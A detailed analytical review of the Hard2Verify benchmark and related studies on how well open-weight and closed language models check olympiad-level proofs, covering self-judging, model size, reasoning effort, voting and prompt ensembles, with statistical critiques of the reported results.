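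The support for it in Hard2Verify is thin. The team judged the match with solving ability by eye, and measured solving on these problems only for the three models that wrote the solutions. Those three do rank in the same order as authors and as checkers of steps. The distances between them are very different, though. Claude's share of sound steps was only 7 points below Gemini's, but its balanced F1 as a checker was 23 points lower. (Claude looks much weaker as an author if only complete proofs count, with 4 sound solutions out of 72 against 38 out of 128 for the other two together.)

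The three models also judged their own steps more accurately than they wrote them. Pooled over all the problems, the published rates give these figures:

| Model | Own steps that were sound | Own steps judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.2% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.7% | 85.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53.4% | 80.0% |

Pandit and colleagues take this as a hopeful sign that verifiers may not need to be as powerful as the models they check. But a verifier that approved every one of GPT-5's steps would be right on 63.2% of them, the same share that GPT-5 wrote correctly. Checking will therefore seem easier than writing for any verifier that rejects more flawed steps than sound ones.

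The catch rates are more informative. GPT-5 caught 158 of the 199 flawed steps in its own proofs, so it could often detect errors in an argument even though it had not produced a correct one. This result counts against a strict version of the explanation, in which a model must solve a problem before it can check a solution. The result isn't decisive, because GPT-5 wrote only one proof per problem and might have succeeded on another attempt.

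A direct test is to train a model to solve problems better and see whether it also gets better at checking solutions. Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) did this in *LeanPRM* with Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters. They trained one copy on 19,200 mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. Its accuracy on separate problems of the same kind rose from 30.0% to 47.5%, but its balanced accuracy at judging whole solutions on Hard2Verify was 33.6, compared with 37.1 for the model before this training. Another copy, trained to check proofs, reached 72.8.

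These figures exaggerate the contrast. Random guessing would score 50, so scores of 33.6 and 37.1 can hardly reflect mathematical judgement alone. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues counted an answer as wrong whenever their program could not read it, so much of the jump to 72.8 may come from learning to answer in the required format. In the original Hard2Verify results, which used a different prompt, Qwen3-8B scored 77.6 on the same task with no special training.

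Other tests in the same study are less open to this objection. On ProcessBench, where the untrained model already had an F1 of 74.3, training it to solve problems lowered the score to 71.2. On IMO-GradingBench, a collection of olympiad proofs with human grades, balanced accuracy fell from 53.8 to 52.4. The model got better at solving problems here but not at checking them. The experiment covers one small model trained on problems with short answers, and it can't rule out that solving ability is necessary for checking but not sufficient. Still, it makes it unlikely that a model becomes a good verifier merely by getting better at finding answers.

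### A different prompt changes the scores

Solving ability also can't explain why a model's score changes when the question is put differently. For the main first-error results, the critics had to name the first wrong step directly. Pandit and colleagues also calculated the first error from the answers to the step task, in which a critic labels every step in turn. These are the balanced F1 scores under both methods:

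| Critic | Type | Asked for the first error | Asked to label every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | closed | 69.7 | 75.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | open | 60.6 | 64.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | closed | 52.5 | 62.8 |
| gpt-oss-20B | open | 45.3 | 57.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | open | 50.8 | 55.4 |
| o4-mini | closed | 57.6 | 53.4 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | open | 45.2 | 33.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | closed | 21.3 | 11.9 |

The team guesses that labelling each step forces a model to inspect the proof more closely, which helps strong verifiers and can hurt weak ones. They advise anyone using a verifier to try both prompts.

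Labelling every step makes the gap larger. GPT-5's lead over gpt-oss-120B grows from 9 points to 11, and the gap between the medians grows from 21.5 to 28.4. Gemini's lead over Qwen3-235B grows from under 2 points to more than 7, so their near-tie was largely a result of the prompt.

For a sound solution, both prompts have the same right answer, that nothing is wrong. Yet Gemini gave that answer for 34 of the 42 sound solutions when it labelled every step, and for only 22 when it had to name the first error. gpt-oss-20B fell from 38 to 22. Perhaps asking for the first error encourages these models to find one. Some answers may also have been unreadable or cut off at the token limit. Pandit and colleagues do not report how often either happened, so it is impossible to separate these causes or to know whether the limit hurt open or closed models more.

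### Closed models judging their own solutions

Closed models that were also among the critics wrote all 200 solutions. This could distort the comparison if models are more lenient with their own work or recognise their own style of argument. Each table cell gives the catch rate on steps first, then the pass rate.

| Verifier | Steps by GPT-5 | Steps by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Steps by Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
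| GPT-5 | 79.4 / 96.2 | 74.0 / 92.1 | 80.5 / 94.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4 / 85.1 | 74.6 / 92.9 | 80.5 / 87.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.1 / 98.5 | 24.9 / 98.9 | 61.8 / 95.9 |

GPT-5 and Gemini each accepted a larger share of the correct steps in their own solutions than in any other model's. Excluding GPT-5's own solutions lowers its balanced F1 on steps only from 85.8 to 85.3, so self-judging does not explain its lead over gpt-oss-120B.

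Gemini caught a smaller share of the errors in its own proofs than in any other model's. Pandit and colleagues link this to earlier findings that language models struggle to correct themselves. But GPT-5 also caught its smallest share of errors in Gemini's proofs, and that share was almost the same as Gemini's, so a simpler explanation is that Gemini's mistakes were harder to see.

Claude's score depends heavily on its own solutions. It caught 62% of the flawed steps in them but only a quarter of those in solutions by GPT-5 and Gemini. Without its own solutions, its balanced F1 would drop from 60.4 to 39.9. Part of the reason could be that Claude's errors were easier to catch, as *Variation in Verification* found for errors in weaker models' solutions. But GPT-5 and Gemini caught only a slightly higher share of the errors in Claude's solutions than in the other solutions, so easier errors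 alone do not explain such a large difference.

The team did not publish these rates for the open-weight critics, so the paper doesn't show whether some authors' proofs were also harder for them to judge.

### How certain the lead is

With 42 sound and 158 flawed solutions, the percentages translate into small counts. On first errors, GPT-5 located the mistake in 99 of the flawed solutions and gpt-oss-120B in 78. A rough 95% interval for the difference, treating the two results as independent samples, comes from:

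$$\frac{99-78}{158}\approx 13.3\%, \qquad 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.627\times 0.373+0.494\times 0.506}{158}}\approx 10.8\%$$

The lead in catch rate could therefore be anywhere from about 2 to 24 points. Because both models judged the same solutions, comparing their verdicts on each solution would probably narrow the range. But the 200 solutions answer only 80 problems, so they are not fully independent, and accounting for that would tend to widen it.

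GPT-5's lead is clearer on whole solutions. It rejected 148 of the 158 flawed ones, while gpt-oss-120B rejected 126, a difference of 14 points with a rough interval of 7 to 21. On first errors, GPT-5's catch rate was 27 points higher than Qwen3-235B's, with an interval of 16 to 37. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain GPT-5's position at the top, but it could easily explain many of the small differences further down, such as the 0.6 points between gpt-oss-120B and GPT-5-mini on first errors.

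The step results include many more data points, with 780 flawed steps, but those steps are far from independent. Every step that relies on an error also counts as wrong, so a verifier that spots one mistake may then label several later steps correctly.

Errors in the human labels may also hide part of the gap. Huang and colleagues tested models on IMO-GradingBench with a procedure that checks each proof several times and rejects it if any check finds an error. They then read a sample of the proofs that the human graders had accepted but the models had rejected. Of 20 such rejections by GPT-5, nine pointed to a critical error that the graders had missed, nine pointed to something minor, and two were nonsense. For the open-weight Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 were nonsense. If Hard2Verify contains similar labelling errors, strong verifiers lose marks on it for correctly rejecting flawed proofs. It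 may contain fewer such errors, because its solutions went through three rounds of review after the first grading.

### Why the PRM scores fell so far

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B averaged 78.3 on ProcessBench but scored 37.3 on the first-error task of Hard2Verify. Pandit and colleagues point out that process reward models (PRMs) learn whether a step could still lead to the right final answer, which is of limited use for a proof that has no final answer. The subtler mistakes of frontier models probably also contributed to the lower score.

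The PRM flagged 78% of the flawed solutions, but its first low score fell on the step containing the error in only 28% of them. It rejected 8 of the sound solutions and accepted 10.

The team scored the PRMs on fewer solutions than it used for the critics. It set each PRM's threshold with 100 randomly chosen solutions from Hard2Verify. The published percentages imply that it then scored most of the PRMs on the other 100, of which 18 were sound and 82 flawed. For the two Skywork models, the percentages fit 17 sound and 73 flawed solutions, and the paper does not explain the missing ten. With so few sound solutions, each one moves a PRM's pass rate by almost 6 points. The fall from 78.3 to 37.3 is too large to be an accident of the sample, but the exact value of the lower figure is not reliable.

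The thresholds also had to serve all three tasks at once. One chosen only for first errors might have given a somewhat higher score.

Pandit and colleagues misleadingly describe the Qwen PRMs as "significantly below random guess performance" on first errors. They assume that a random guesser gets 50% of both the sound and the flawed solutions right. But the solutions average about nine steps, so a random answer would be right about one time in ten, for a balanced F1 of around 10. The PRM's 37.3 is poor but well above that. Using the same baseline, they also say that Seed-OSS-36B beats random guessing and Qwen3-30B-A3B does not. In their table, however, both models exceed 50 in balanced accuracy, and only Qwen3-30B-A3B exceeds 50 in balanced F1.

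Zhou and colleagues cite Hard2Verify as evidence that recent Qwen3 models, which are general models, outperform much larger specialised verifiers. This is true for judging steps, where Qwen3-8B scored 53.5 and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 35.5. It is less clear for finding first errors, where Qwen3-8B scored 34.3, slightly below the PRM.

### Results from newer models

The critics in the original comparison date from 2025 or earlier. In 2026, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues ran four newer closed models on Hard2Verify, three times each. Average balanced accuracy in judging whole solutions was 81.0 for Claude Opus 5, 83.1 for Claude Sonnet 5, 85.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 86.0 for Claude Fable 5.1, all below GPT-5's 89.7 in the original study.

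The two studies used different prompts, and with only 42 sound solutions, GPT-5's score is uncertain by about 6 points in either direction, so the results don't show that closed models have become worse at checking proofs. They do suggest that Hard2Verify doesn't separate the best models well. They don't show whether the gap has closed, because the only open-weight models in that study have 8 billion parameters or fewer.

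*AdvancedMathBench* gives some evidence that the gap has narrowed for the strongest models. On its stricter score, which also depends on the verifiers' explanations, the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest balanced F1 at 65.1, and GPT-5.5 scored 64.9. Another model decided whether each explanation matched the experts', so the 0.2-point lead is best read as a tie.

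## Model size, thinking time and the gpt-oss models

Closed models could be better checkers because they are bigger, or because they spend longer on each solution. Their developers keep the sizes secret, so outsiders can test the effect of size only on open-weight models. Many of these come in families of several sizes, and comparing models within a family keeps more of the training constant than comparing models from different companies.

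### Larger models from the same family

Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is the largest family that Pandit and colleagues tested on Hard2Verify. Some of its models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, uses 3 billion of its 30 billion. The scores are balanced F1.

| Model | Parameters in use | First error, asked directly | First error, from step labels | Steps |
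|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 34.3 | 29.1 | 53.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 billion | 37.3 | 33.3 | 52.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 billion | 50.5 | 47.3 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 26.8 | 31.1 | 51.8 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 3 billion | 43.1 | 44.9 | 54.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 22 billion | 50.8 | 55.4 | 64.0 |

The largest model has the best score in every column, but the other models' scores don't consistently rise with size, measured by either total or active parameters. Qwen3-32B is the oddest case. When asked for the first error, it named the right step in 25 of the 158 flawed solutions, while Qwen3-30B-A3B did so in 58, a difference too large to be chance. Qwen3-32B also scored below Qwen3-8B, which found 36, but chance could explain that gap, and Qwen3-32B did better when the models labeled every step. The results therefore show no clear gain in going from 8 to 32 billion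 parameters.

Size helped even less in the older Qwen2.5 family. Its general models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters scored 16.0, 18.9 and 16.4 on first errors. The process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM scored 32.5 with 7 billion parameters and 37.3 with 72 billion, but the published rates show that the larger version accepted only two more sound solutions and located only two more errors. On step labels, the larger version scored lower than the smaller one, at 35.5 against 42.4.

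A newer small model can beat a much larger old one. Qwen3-8B scored 34.3 on first errors, twice the score of Qwen2.5-72B, which has nine times as many parameters. Qwen3-8B was trained differently and also reasons at length before it answers, so this comparison can't separate the effects of those two advantages. Scores rise more steadily with size in *PRIME* (2026), a test on mathematics and engineering problems, but that trend can't separate them either because it compares models from different families.

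### When a stronger verifier helps

*Variation in Verification* offers one reason why extra ability only sometimes makes a model a better checker. In the study, 15 models solved problems and checked each other's solutions. Fourteen were open-weight models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was the closed GPT-4o. A problem counted as hard if the models rarely solved it in 64 attempts each, and a solution counted as correct if its final answer was right.

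Across all the mathematics problems, better solvers were also better checkers, and the relationship was nearly linear. It held best on problems of medium difficulty. On problems that the models as a group solved 20 to 30% of the time, Qwen3-32B succeeded in about 60% of attempts and Qwen2.5-72B in about 40%, yet both had a balanced accuracy of around 70% as checkers. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything but were about 10 points apart as checkers.

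The researchers suggest that even the best of these models were not good enough at the hard problems to check solutions to them reliably. They argue that on easy problems, a verifier needs something besides solving ability, such as skill at spotting subtle mistakes.

A verifier that compares a solution's answer with its own may reject a correct solution because its own answer is wrong. On the hard problems, 39.1% of GPT-4o's wrongful rejections contained this kind of mistake, according to another model's review of its explanations.

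Qwen2.5-72B caught a smaller share of flawed solutions as the models that wrote them got stronger, falling from 68% for Llama-3.1-8B to 17% for Qwen3-32B.

The study then used GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as filters, discarding the solutions they rejected and measuring how much this raised the share of correct ones. GPT-4o's advantage shrank on the easiest problems, on the hardest ones, and on solutions by strong writers. The smaller gap is weak evidence in favor of the small model, because in those cases neither filter raised the share by more than about 10 percentage points.

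On Hard2Verify, the critics' catch rates on steps ranged from 10 to 79%. The earlier study's results might suggest that all verifiers would do about equally badly, because Hard2Verify combines hard problems with strong writers. A plausible explanation for the wide range is that GPT-5 is good enough at olympiad mathematics to check it, while the models in the earlier study were all below that level. If so, a gap between open and closed models can appear on hard problems when the best closed models reach that level, and narrow again when open models reach it too.

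Even then, the ability to write proofs does not guarantee the ability to check them. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote far better proofs than gpt-oss-120B, scoring 59.0 against 20.5 on undergraduate problems and 40.0 against 2.2 on doctoral-exam problems. As checkers, the two had balanced F1 scores of 54.4 and 55.0. (The paper prints exactly the same verdict scores for gpt-oss-120B and another model, which may be a copying slip. On the stricter score that also depends on explanations, Claude was ahead by only 3 points.)

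### More time to think

Reasoning models often have an effort setting that controls how long they think. Pandit and colleagues varied this setting on the step task for three OpenAI models. They report a relative gain of 12.3% for GPT-5, from which its score at low effort can be calculated.

| Model | Low effort | High effort | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | about 76 | 85.8 | about 9 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 61.5 | 74.6 | 13.2 |
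| gpt-oss-20B | 59.7 | 70.9 | 11.2 |

Reasoning effort mattered far more than model size for the gpt-oss models. Moving from gpt-oss-20B to gpt-oss-120B added less than 2 points at low effort and less than 4 at high effort. The 20B model at high effort scored more than 9 points higher than the 120B model at low effort.

The open-weight models gained more from thinking than GPT-5 did, and GPT-5's lead over gpt-oss-120B fell from about 15 points at low effort to 11 at high effort. But GPT-5 at low effort scored slightly higher than gpt-oss-120B at high effort. Thinking time therefore explains some of the differences between verifiers but probably not this gap. This is tentative because GPT-5 may write more at low effort than gpt-oss-120B does.

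Other studies also found that thinking helps. In *PRIME*, the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B beat the ordinary version by more than 8%, and Naik and colleagues found that higher effort made every model's verdicts more consistent. But at some point, extra effort can stop improving a model's judgments. In *AdvancedMathBench*, moving GPT-5.5 from high effort to a still higher setting raised its score for writing undergraduate proofs from 53.3 to 64.5, while its balanced F1 for judging proofs stayed at 76.0.

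### Many quick checks

A user can also use more computation by running many short checks and combining the verdicts. Pandit and colleagues tried this with gpt-oss-20B at low effort, aiming to match its high-effort score. They collected 32 answers for each solution, drew between 4 and 16 of them at random, and labelled each step by majority vote, but the score hardly changed.

They suggest that checking steps is sequential by nature, so spending more time on each step helps more than making several "rushed" judgments. This is an intuition that they did not test separately. The experiment covers one small model, one task and one way of combining the answers.

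The voting rule alone could produce the same result. Suppose a verifier has a 70% chance of flagging each error in the easier half, a 30% chance of flagging each error in the harder half, and a 3% chance of wrongly flagging each sound step. A single check then catches half of the errors on average. With 15 independent checks, a majority vote catches 95% of the easier errors but only 5% of the harder ones, so the average is still half. If four flags out of 15 are enough to reject a step, the catch rate rises to about 85%, and fewer than one sound step in a thousand is wrongly rejected. Real verifiers don't fit this example exactly, because they miss some errors and wrongly flag some sound steps on every check.

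Results from a different set-up fit this second explanation. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-120B judge whole solutions from Hard2Verify repeatedly. They set the number of rejections needed to fail a solution so that the verifier wrongly failed at most 5% of the valid ones, then measured how many flawed ones it caught. Voting raised the share caught from 54.4% with a single check to 69.2%, though adding more votes helped only up to a point.

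Their own method, OSVerify, helped more. It splits a solution into smaller and smaller parts and has the model look for possible errors in each. The model then takes up one suspected error at a time and decides, over several attempts, whether it is imaginary, minor or fatal. The idea is that confirming a particular error is easier than finding it. These are the catch rates on Hard2Verify with the same 5% limit:

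| Method | gpt-oss-120B (open) | GPT-5-mini (closed) | Closed lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single check | 54.4 | 66.3 | 11.9 |
| Voting | 69.2 | 82.9 | 13.7 |
| OSVerify | 84.7 | 85.7 | 1.0 |

Voting left the gap about the same, while OSVerify almost removed it. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify beat voting whenever both used the same number of tokens, so extra computation doesn't explain all of its benefit. On a set of Putnam problems, however, GPT-5-mini kept a 12.5-point lead even with OSVerify.

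The figures overstate the performance of every method with an adjustable threshold, because Nie and colleagues chose the threshold on the same solutions they used for scoring. The *Notes* list only 37 valid solutions in their version of Hard2Verify, so the 5% limit allows a verifier to wrongly reject only one. The comparison also uses GPT-5-mini as the closed model rather than the stronger GPT-5.

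*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) warns that adding models to a panel of judges may make the panel more likely to accept a wrong answer if the models share blind spots. In the example above, adding judges to a majority vote makes the panel more likely to accept the harder errors.

### Open weights from a closed laboratory

The gpt-oss models are close to a natural experiment because OpenAI released their weights while keeping its other leading models closed. If open-weight models check reasoning badly because of something they all share, the gpt-oss models should perform like other companies' open models. If the developer's training methods matter more, they should perform like OpenAI's closed models.

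The next table adds release dates and Epoch Capabilities Index scores to the Hard2Verify scores. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into this index of general capability. The index score for Qwen3-235B is for the July 2025 version of the model.

| Model | Weights | Release | Index | Steps | Whole solutions | First errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
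| o3 | closed | 16 April 2025 | 147.3 | 75.3 | 82.6 | 57.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | open | 25 July 2025 | 145.8 | 64.0 | 77.9 | 50.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B | open | 5 August 2025 | 140.8 | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | closed | 7 August 2025 | 145.6 | 78.7 | 81.9 | 60.0 |
| GPT-5 | closed | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |

As a checker, gpt-oss-120B performs similarly to o3 and GPT-5-mini. It beat Qwen3-235B by 6 to 11 points, even though Qwen3-235B is almost twice as large and has a higher index score. Epoch AI estimates that the two took nearly the same amount of computation to train, about 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations for gpt-oss-120B and 4.8 × 10²⁴ for Qwen3-235B. Size, general capability and training computation therefore don't explain why gpt-oss-120B is the better checker. The most likely remaining explanation is how OpenAI trained it, including the data it used.

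Publishing a model's weights doesn't change its verdicts, so release policy can matter only indirectly, through which models a company is willing to release openly. OpenAI kept its best model closed. GPT-5 came out two days after gpt-oss-120B and beat it on all three tasks. Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-5's training computation, which is marked as speculative, is about 13 times the figure for gpt-oss-120B.

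The comparison can't show what in OpenAI's training made the difference. The company may have trained the models on more mathematics, rewarded them for checking, or used its closed models to produce training data, and any of these would lead to much the same test scores. The comparison also covers only one company, which chose what to release and never offered the same model as both open-weight and closed.

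Other developers' open models overtook gpt-oss as verifiers within a year. In *AdvancedMathBench*, published in July 2026, gpt-oss-120B scored 47.9 on the stricter measure, while open-weight models from four Chinese companies scored between 58.5 and 65.1.

### The gap in months

Another measure of the gap is how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. On Hard2Verify, gpt-oss-120B roughly matched o3, which came out 111 days earlier.

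This looks much like Epoch AI's estimate for general capability. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best open model available and finds the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. An open model can therefore count as having caught up while its score is still somewhat lower. Requiring a strictly higher score increases the average delay from four months to six.

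The two figures agree mostly by coincidence. gpt-oss-120B matched o3 at checking proofs, but it is 6.5 points below o3 on Epoch AI's index of general capability.

Comparing a different pair of models would also have given a very different delay. gpt-oss-120B beat GPT-5-mini on two of the three tasks and came out two days before it. In *AdvancedMathBench*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro tied with GPT-5.5 on the stricter score, and the two were released one day apart. But no open-weight model in Hard2Verify matched GPT-5. Excluding OpenAI's open models, none had matched o3 either by October 2025, six months after its release. The o3 comparison therefore mainly reflects how soon OpenAI chose to release an open model about as good at checking as its earlier closed one.

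The delay also varies between tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts it at about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

Epoch AI warns that its estimate may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers tune them more heavily to public benchmarks. Closed laboratories also sometimes hold back their best models. A LessWrong post, *how far behind are open models*, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that private tests may exaggerate the gap, because researchers often run open models through outside providers that can degrade their performance. Hard2Verify is public, so any open model released since October 2025 could have been trained on its problems and labels.

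## Proof checking without a reference solution

Open-weight models may be able to find many of the errors they miss, but not reliably. Naik and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania argued for this explanation in April 2026. The small open-weight models they tested trailed two leading closed models by about 10 points when judging olympiad proofs, but better prompts brought one of them level with Gemini 3.1 Pro. If they are right, part of the gap comes from how people use the models, and closing that part requires no further training.

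### The gap in accuracy and consistency

The closed models were GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The open-weight models were gpt-oss-20B, gpt-oss-120B, and two Qwen3.5 models with 35 and 122 billion parameters. The proofs came from three human-graded collections: IMO-GradingBench, ProofBench and ProofArena. Naik and colleagues gave the models only the problem and the proof, without a marking scheme. They tried three prompts and ran each model three times.

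Balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6 for the weakest model to 87.7 for the strongest. The small models accepted flawed proofs 13.3 points more often than the closed ones, but rejected sound proofs only 1.1 points more often. As on Hard2Verify, the groups differed almost entirely in how often they caught errors. Averaging the two differences gives a gap in balanced accuracy of about 7 points, less than the headline 10.

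Some of that gap probably comes from differences in thinking time. The open models did not run at high effort in the main results, while GPT-5.2 did in at least one of the comparisons. On a sample of 400 proofs, high effort made the open models more accurate.

The small models trailed by more in self-consistency, by up to 25 points. Naik and colleagues measured this as the share of proofs on which all three runs gave the same verdict. It is a demanding measure. If a model has probability *p* of accepting a particular proof on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance that all three agree is

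$$p^3+(1-p)^3 = 1-3p(1-p).$$

A model that rejects a flawed proof 90% of the time gives the same verdict in all three of three runs only 73% of the time. Agreement across all runs can only fall as more are added, and for Qwen3.5-35B and gpt-oss-120B it fell slowly up to seven runs.

Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a verifier that approves everything is perfectly consistent. But inconsistency matters for explaining the gap, because a model that catches an error on some runs and misses it on others has some ability to detect it, and a better procedure might bring that ability out. Rerunning a model that misses the error every time won't help.

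### How much the prompt matters

A strict prompt known as GIMO lowered GPT-5.2's score by 27.3 points because it made the model reject sound proofs. That drop is more than twice the gap between the best and worst models in the study.

GIMO has the model act as an olympiad grader who must report every issue and may pass a solution "only if every step is rigorously justified". Human graders forgive small omissions, so a model that follows this instruction literally will fail proofs that they passed.

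The same prompt had a large effect in an earlier study, *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025). The study compared it with a milder prompt, OPC, under which a proof passes if it would earn at least 5 of the 7 olympiad points. Its version of ProofBench has 429 proofs, and it counted a grade of 6 or 7 as sound. The published scores imply about 94 sound proofs and 335 flawed ones, from which we can estimate catch rates. Each verdict is the majority of five answers.

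| Open-weight model | Prompt | Catch rate | Pass rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | OPC | 92.1 | 78.5 | 85.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B | GIMO | 99.6 | 26.2 | 62.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | OPC | 60.3 | 91.1 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | GIMO | 95.0 | 55.8 | 75.4 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | OPC | 66.2 | 88.9 | 77.6 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | GIMO | 93.7 | 60.9 | 77.3 |

gpt-oss-120B was the best of the three models by almost 8 points with the OPC prompt and the worst by more than 12 with the GIMO prompt. The other two had nearly the same balanced accuracy with either prompt, but the prompt changed which kind of mistake they made. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, missed 40% of the flawed proofs with OPC and rejected 44% of the sound ones with GIMO.

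This may be because a strong verifier notices more small gaps, and GIMO makes each one grounds for rejection. GPT-5.2's loss would fit this explanation. If so, an evaluation with a single prompt can make a strong verifier look weak, whether its weights are open or closed.

Strict wording can cause trouble outside mathematics too. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026), a study of two computer-science exams, found open-weight graders practical only when the prompt has no strict persona. Some stopped grading altogether when a sentence giving them such a persona was added, but GLM-4-32B was almost unbiased when told to be rigorous.

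### Two ways to miss an error

Naik and colleagues describe two habits that lead small models to accept flawed proofs. One is repeating the flawed argument instead of testing it. Suppose a proof shows that a number is divisible by every prime that divides 12 and concludes that the number is divisible by 12. The conclusion doesn't follow, since 6 is divisible by 2 and 3 but not by 12. A verifier can still restate the argument in its own words (the number is divisible by 2 and by 3, so it is divisible by 12) and mark the step as correct.

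One of the prompts, the Non-Sequitur Detector, lists this kind of inference among common mistakes and tells the model to check every "therefore" against its premises. Another, the False Lemma Verifier, has the model look for a small counterexample to each stated lemma. Both prompts give the model a task other than following the author's reasoning.

The other habit is to fill gaps in the proof without reporting them. Suppose a proof goes from *ka* ≡ *kb* (mod *n*) to *a* ≡ *b* (mod *n*). This step is valid if *k* and *n* have no common factor, but the proof never shows that they have none. A capable verifier may work this out from the problem and then approve the step, even though the author left out that part of the argument.

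To counter this, the Strict Grader prompt tells the model to pretend "not to know much math" and forbids it to fill gaps. The model must also quote a few sentences at a time before analysing them, which makes it harder to skim over a weak passage. The Proof Repair prompt instead uses this habit by having the model openly try to repair the proof. If the model can name a specific change that the proof needs, it must reject the proof.

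Silent repair is a weakness that requires mathematical ability, since the model has to supply the missing step itself. This is some of the better evidence for Naik and colleagues' view, but it applies only to gaps that can be filled, because a model that repeats a false inference may not know that it is false.

### Twelve prompts that find almost every error

To test whether the model had the ability to find the errors, Naik and colleagues used a language model to help search for prompts aimed at particular failures. They settled on twelve prompts, including the original standard one. Across all twelve combined, gpt-oss-120B found all but 3 of 140 errors.

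That sounds close to perfect, but it counts an error as found if any one of the twelve prompts finds it. If each prompt found a given error only 28% of the time, and the attempts were independent, twelve of them would find it at least once about 98% of the time:

$$1-(1-0.28)^{12}\approx 0.98.$$

The result therefore shows that few of the errors were too hard for the model to recognise, but not that it could recognise them reliably. GPT-5-mini supplied the error labels, so the count also depends on how accurately it identified the errors.

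Some of the prompts also look as if they were written for particular proofs. The False Lemma Verifier prompt includes a warning about claims that removing one edge splits a tree into parts of a certain size, with the star graph as a counterexample. This helps if the proof contains that mistake, but it gives the model part of the answer.

A verifier that rejected every proof flagged by any of the twelve prompts would reject too many sound ones. If each prompt wrongly rejected only 5% of sound proofs, independently of the others, together they would reject 46%. Several wrongly reject much more than 5%. The Extreme Skeptic prompt tells the model to assume the proof is wrong and to fail it if it has any doubt about any step. On IMO-GradingBench, this prompt missed few flawed proofs but rejected more of the sound ones. The False Lemma Verifier rarely rejected a sound proof but missed many flawed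 ones. The standard prompt missed more flawed proofs than any of the others.

Mahdavi and colleagues had noticed that a model often finds the mistake in at least one of several judgements of the same proof, so they had the model compare its judgements and choose the best one. On ProofArena, the share of accepted proofs that were sound rose from 46% to 54% for gpt-oss-120B and from 22% to 31% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The models' pass rates fell by 8 and 5 points respectively. So the models could sometimes recognise their better judgements, but most of the proofs Qwen accepted were still flawed.

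### How the final ensemble works

The final method uses eight prompts in twelve calls. The prompts are more lenient than the error-finding prompts, and several tell the model to ignore small gaps that a reader could easily fill.

| Prompt | Calls | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| General Grading | 5 | Estimate a grade from 0 to 7 and accept only a 7 |
| Per-Step Grading | 1 | Look for the first wrong or unjustified step |
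| Skeptical Grading | 1 | Try hard to find a flaw, but reject only for a specific, unfixable one |
| Entailment Analysis | 1 | Compare what the proof shows with what the problem asks |
| Per-Claim Analysis | 1 | List every claim and decide whether any doubtful one is fatal |
| Theorem Usage Analysis | 1 | Check that the conditions of each theorem hold |
| Topic-Specific Grading, first version | 1 | Be lenient about computation in geometry and strict in number theory and combinatorics |
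| Topic-Specific Grading, second version | 1 | Check that every case is covered, with extra checks for number theory |

Each call ends in "correct" or "incorrect", and the ensemble accepts the proof if at least eight of the twelve verdicts are "correct". Five rejections are enough to fail a proof, so the five General Grading calls can do so on their own. The seven specialised prompts can't pass a proof unless at least one General Grading call also returns "correct".

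Naik and colleagues report gains of up to 9.1 points in accuracy and 15.9 in self-consistency. On ProofBench, Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy rose 9.7 points, from 75.5 to 85.2. This exceeds the stated maximum of 9.1, perhaps because that maximum refers to averages over the three sets.

For Qwen3.5-35B and gpt-oss-120B, the variety of prompts mattered, not only the number of calls. Repeating the best single prompt twelve times was less accurate and less consistent than using the ensemble, even when the best voting threshold for the repeated prompt was chosen afterwards. When a model is unsure about a proof, repeated calls can produce a vote count close to the threshold, and the verdict then flips from one run to the next. Different prompts lead to less similar mistakes, so their combined verdict is steadier.

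A single long prompt that merged all twelve prompts did about as well as the standard prompt. The ensemble gives the model information that the standard prompt leaves out, most importantly that a proof graded below 7 counts as incorrect. If this information explained the ensemble's gain, the merged prompt should have captured much of it. The gain seems instead to come from giving the model one narrow task at a time.

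Open models using the ensemble without high reasoning effort beat the same models using a single prompt at high effort, except that gpt-oss-120B had higher balanced accuracy with the single prompt at high effort. Combining the ensemble with high effort worked better than high effort alone.

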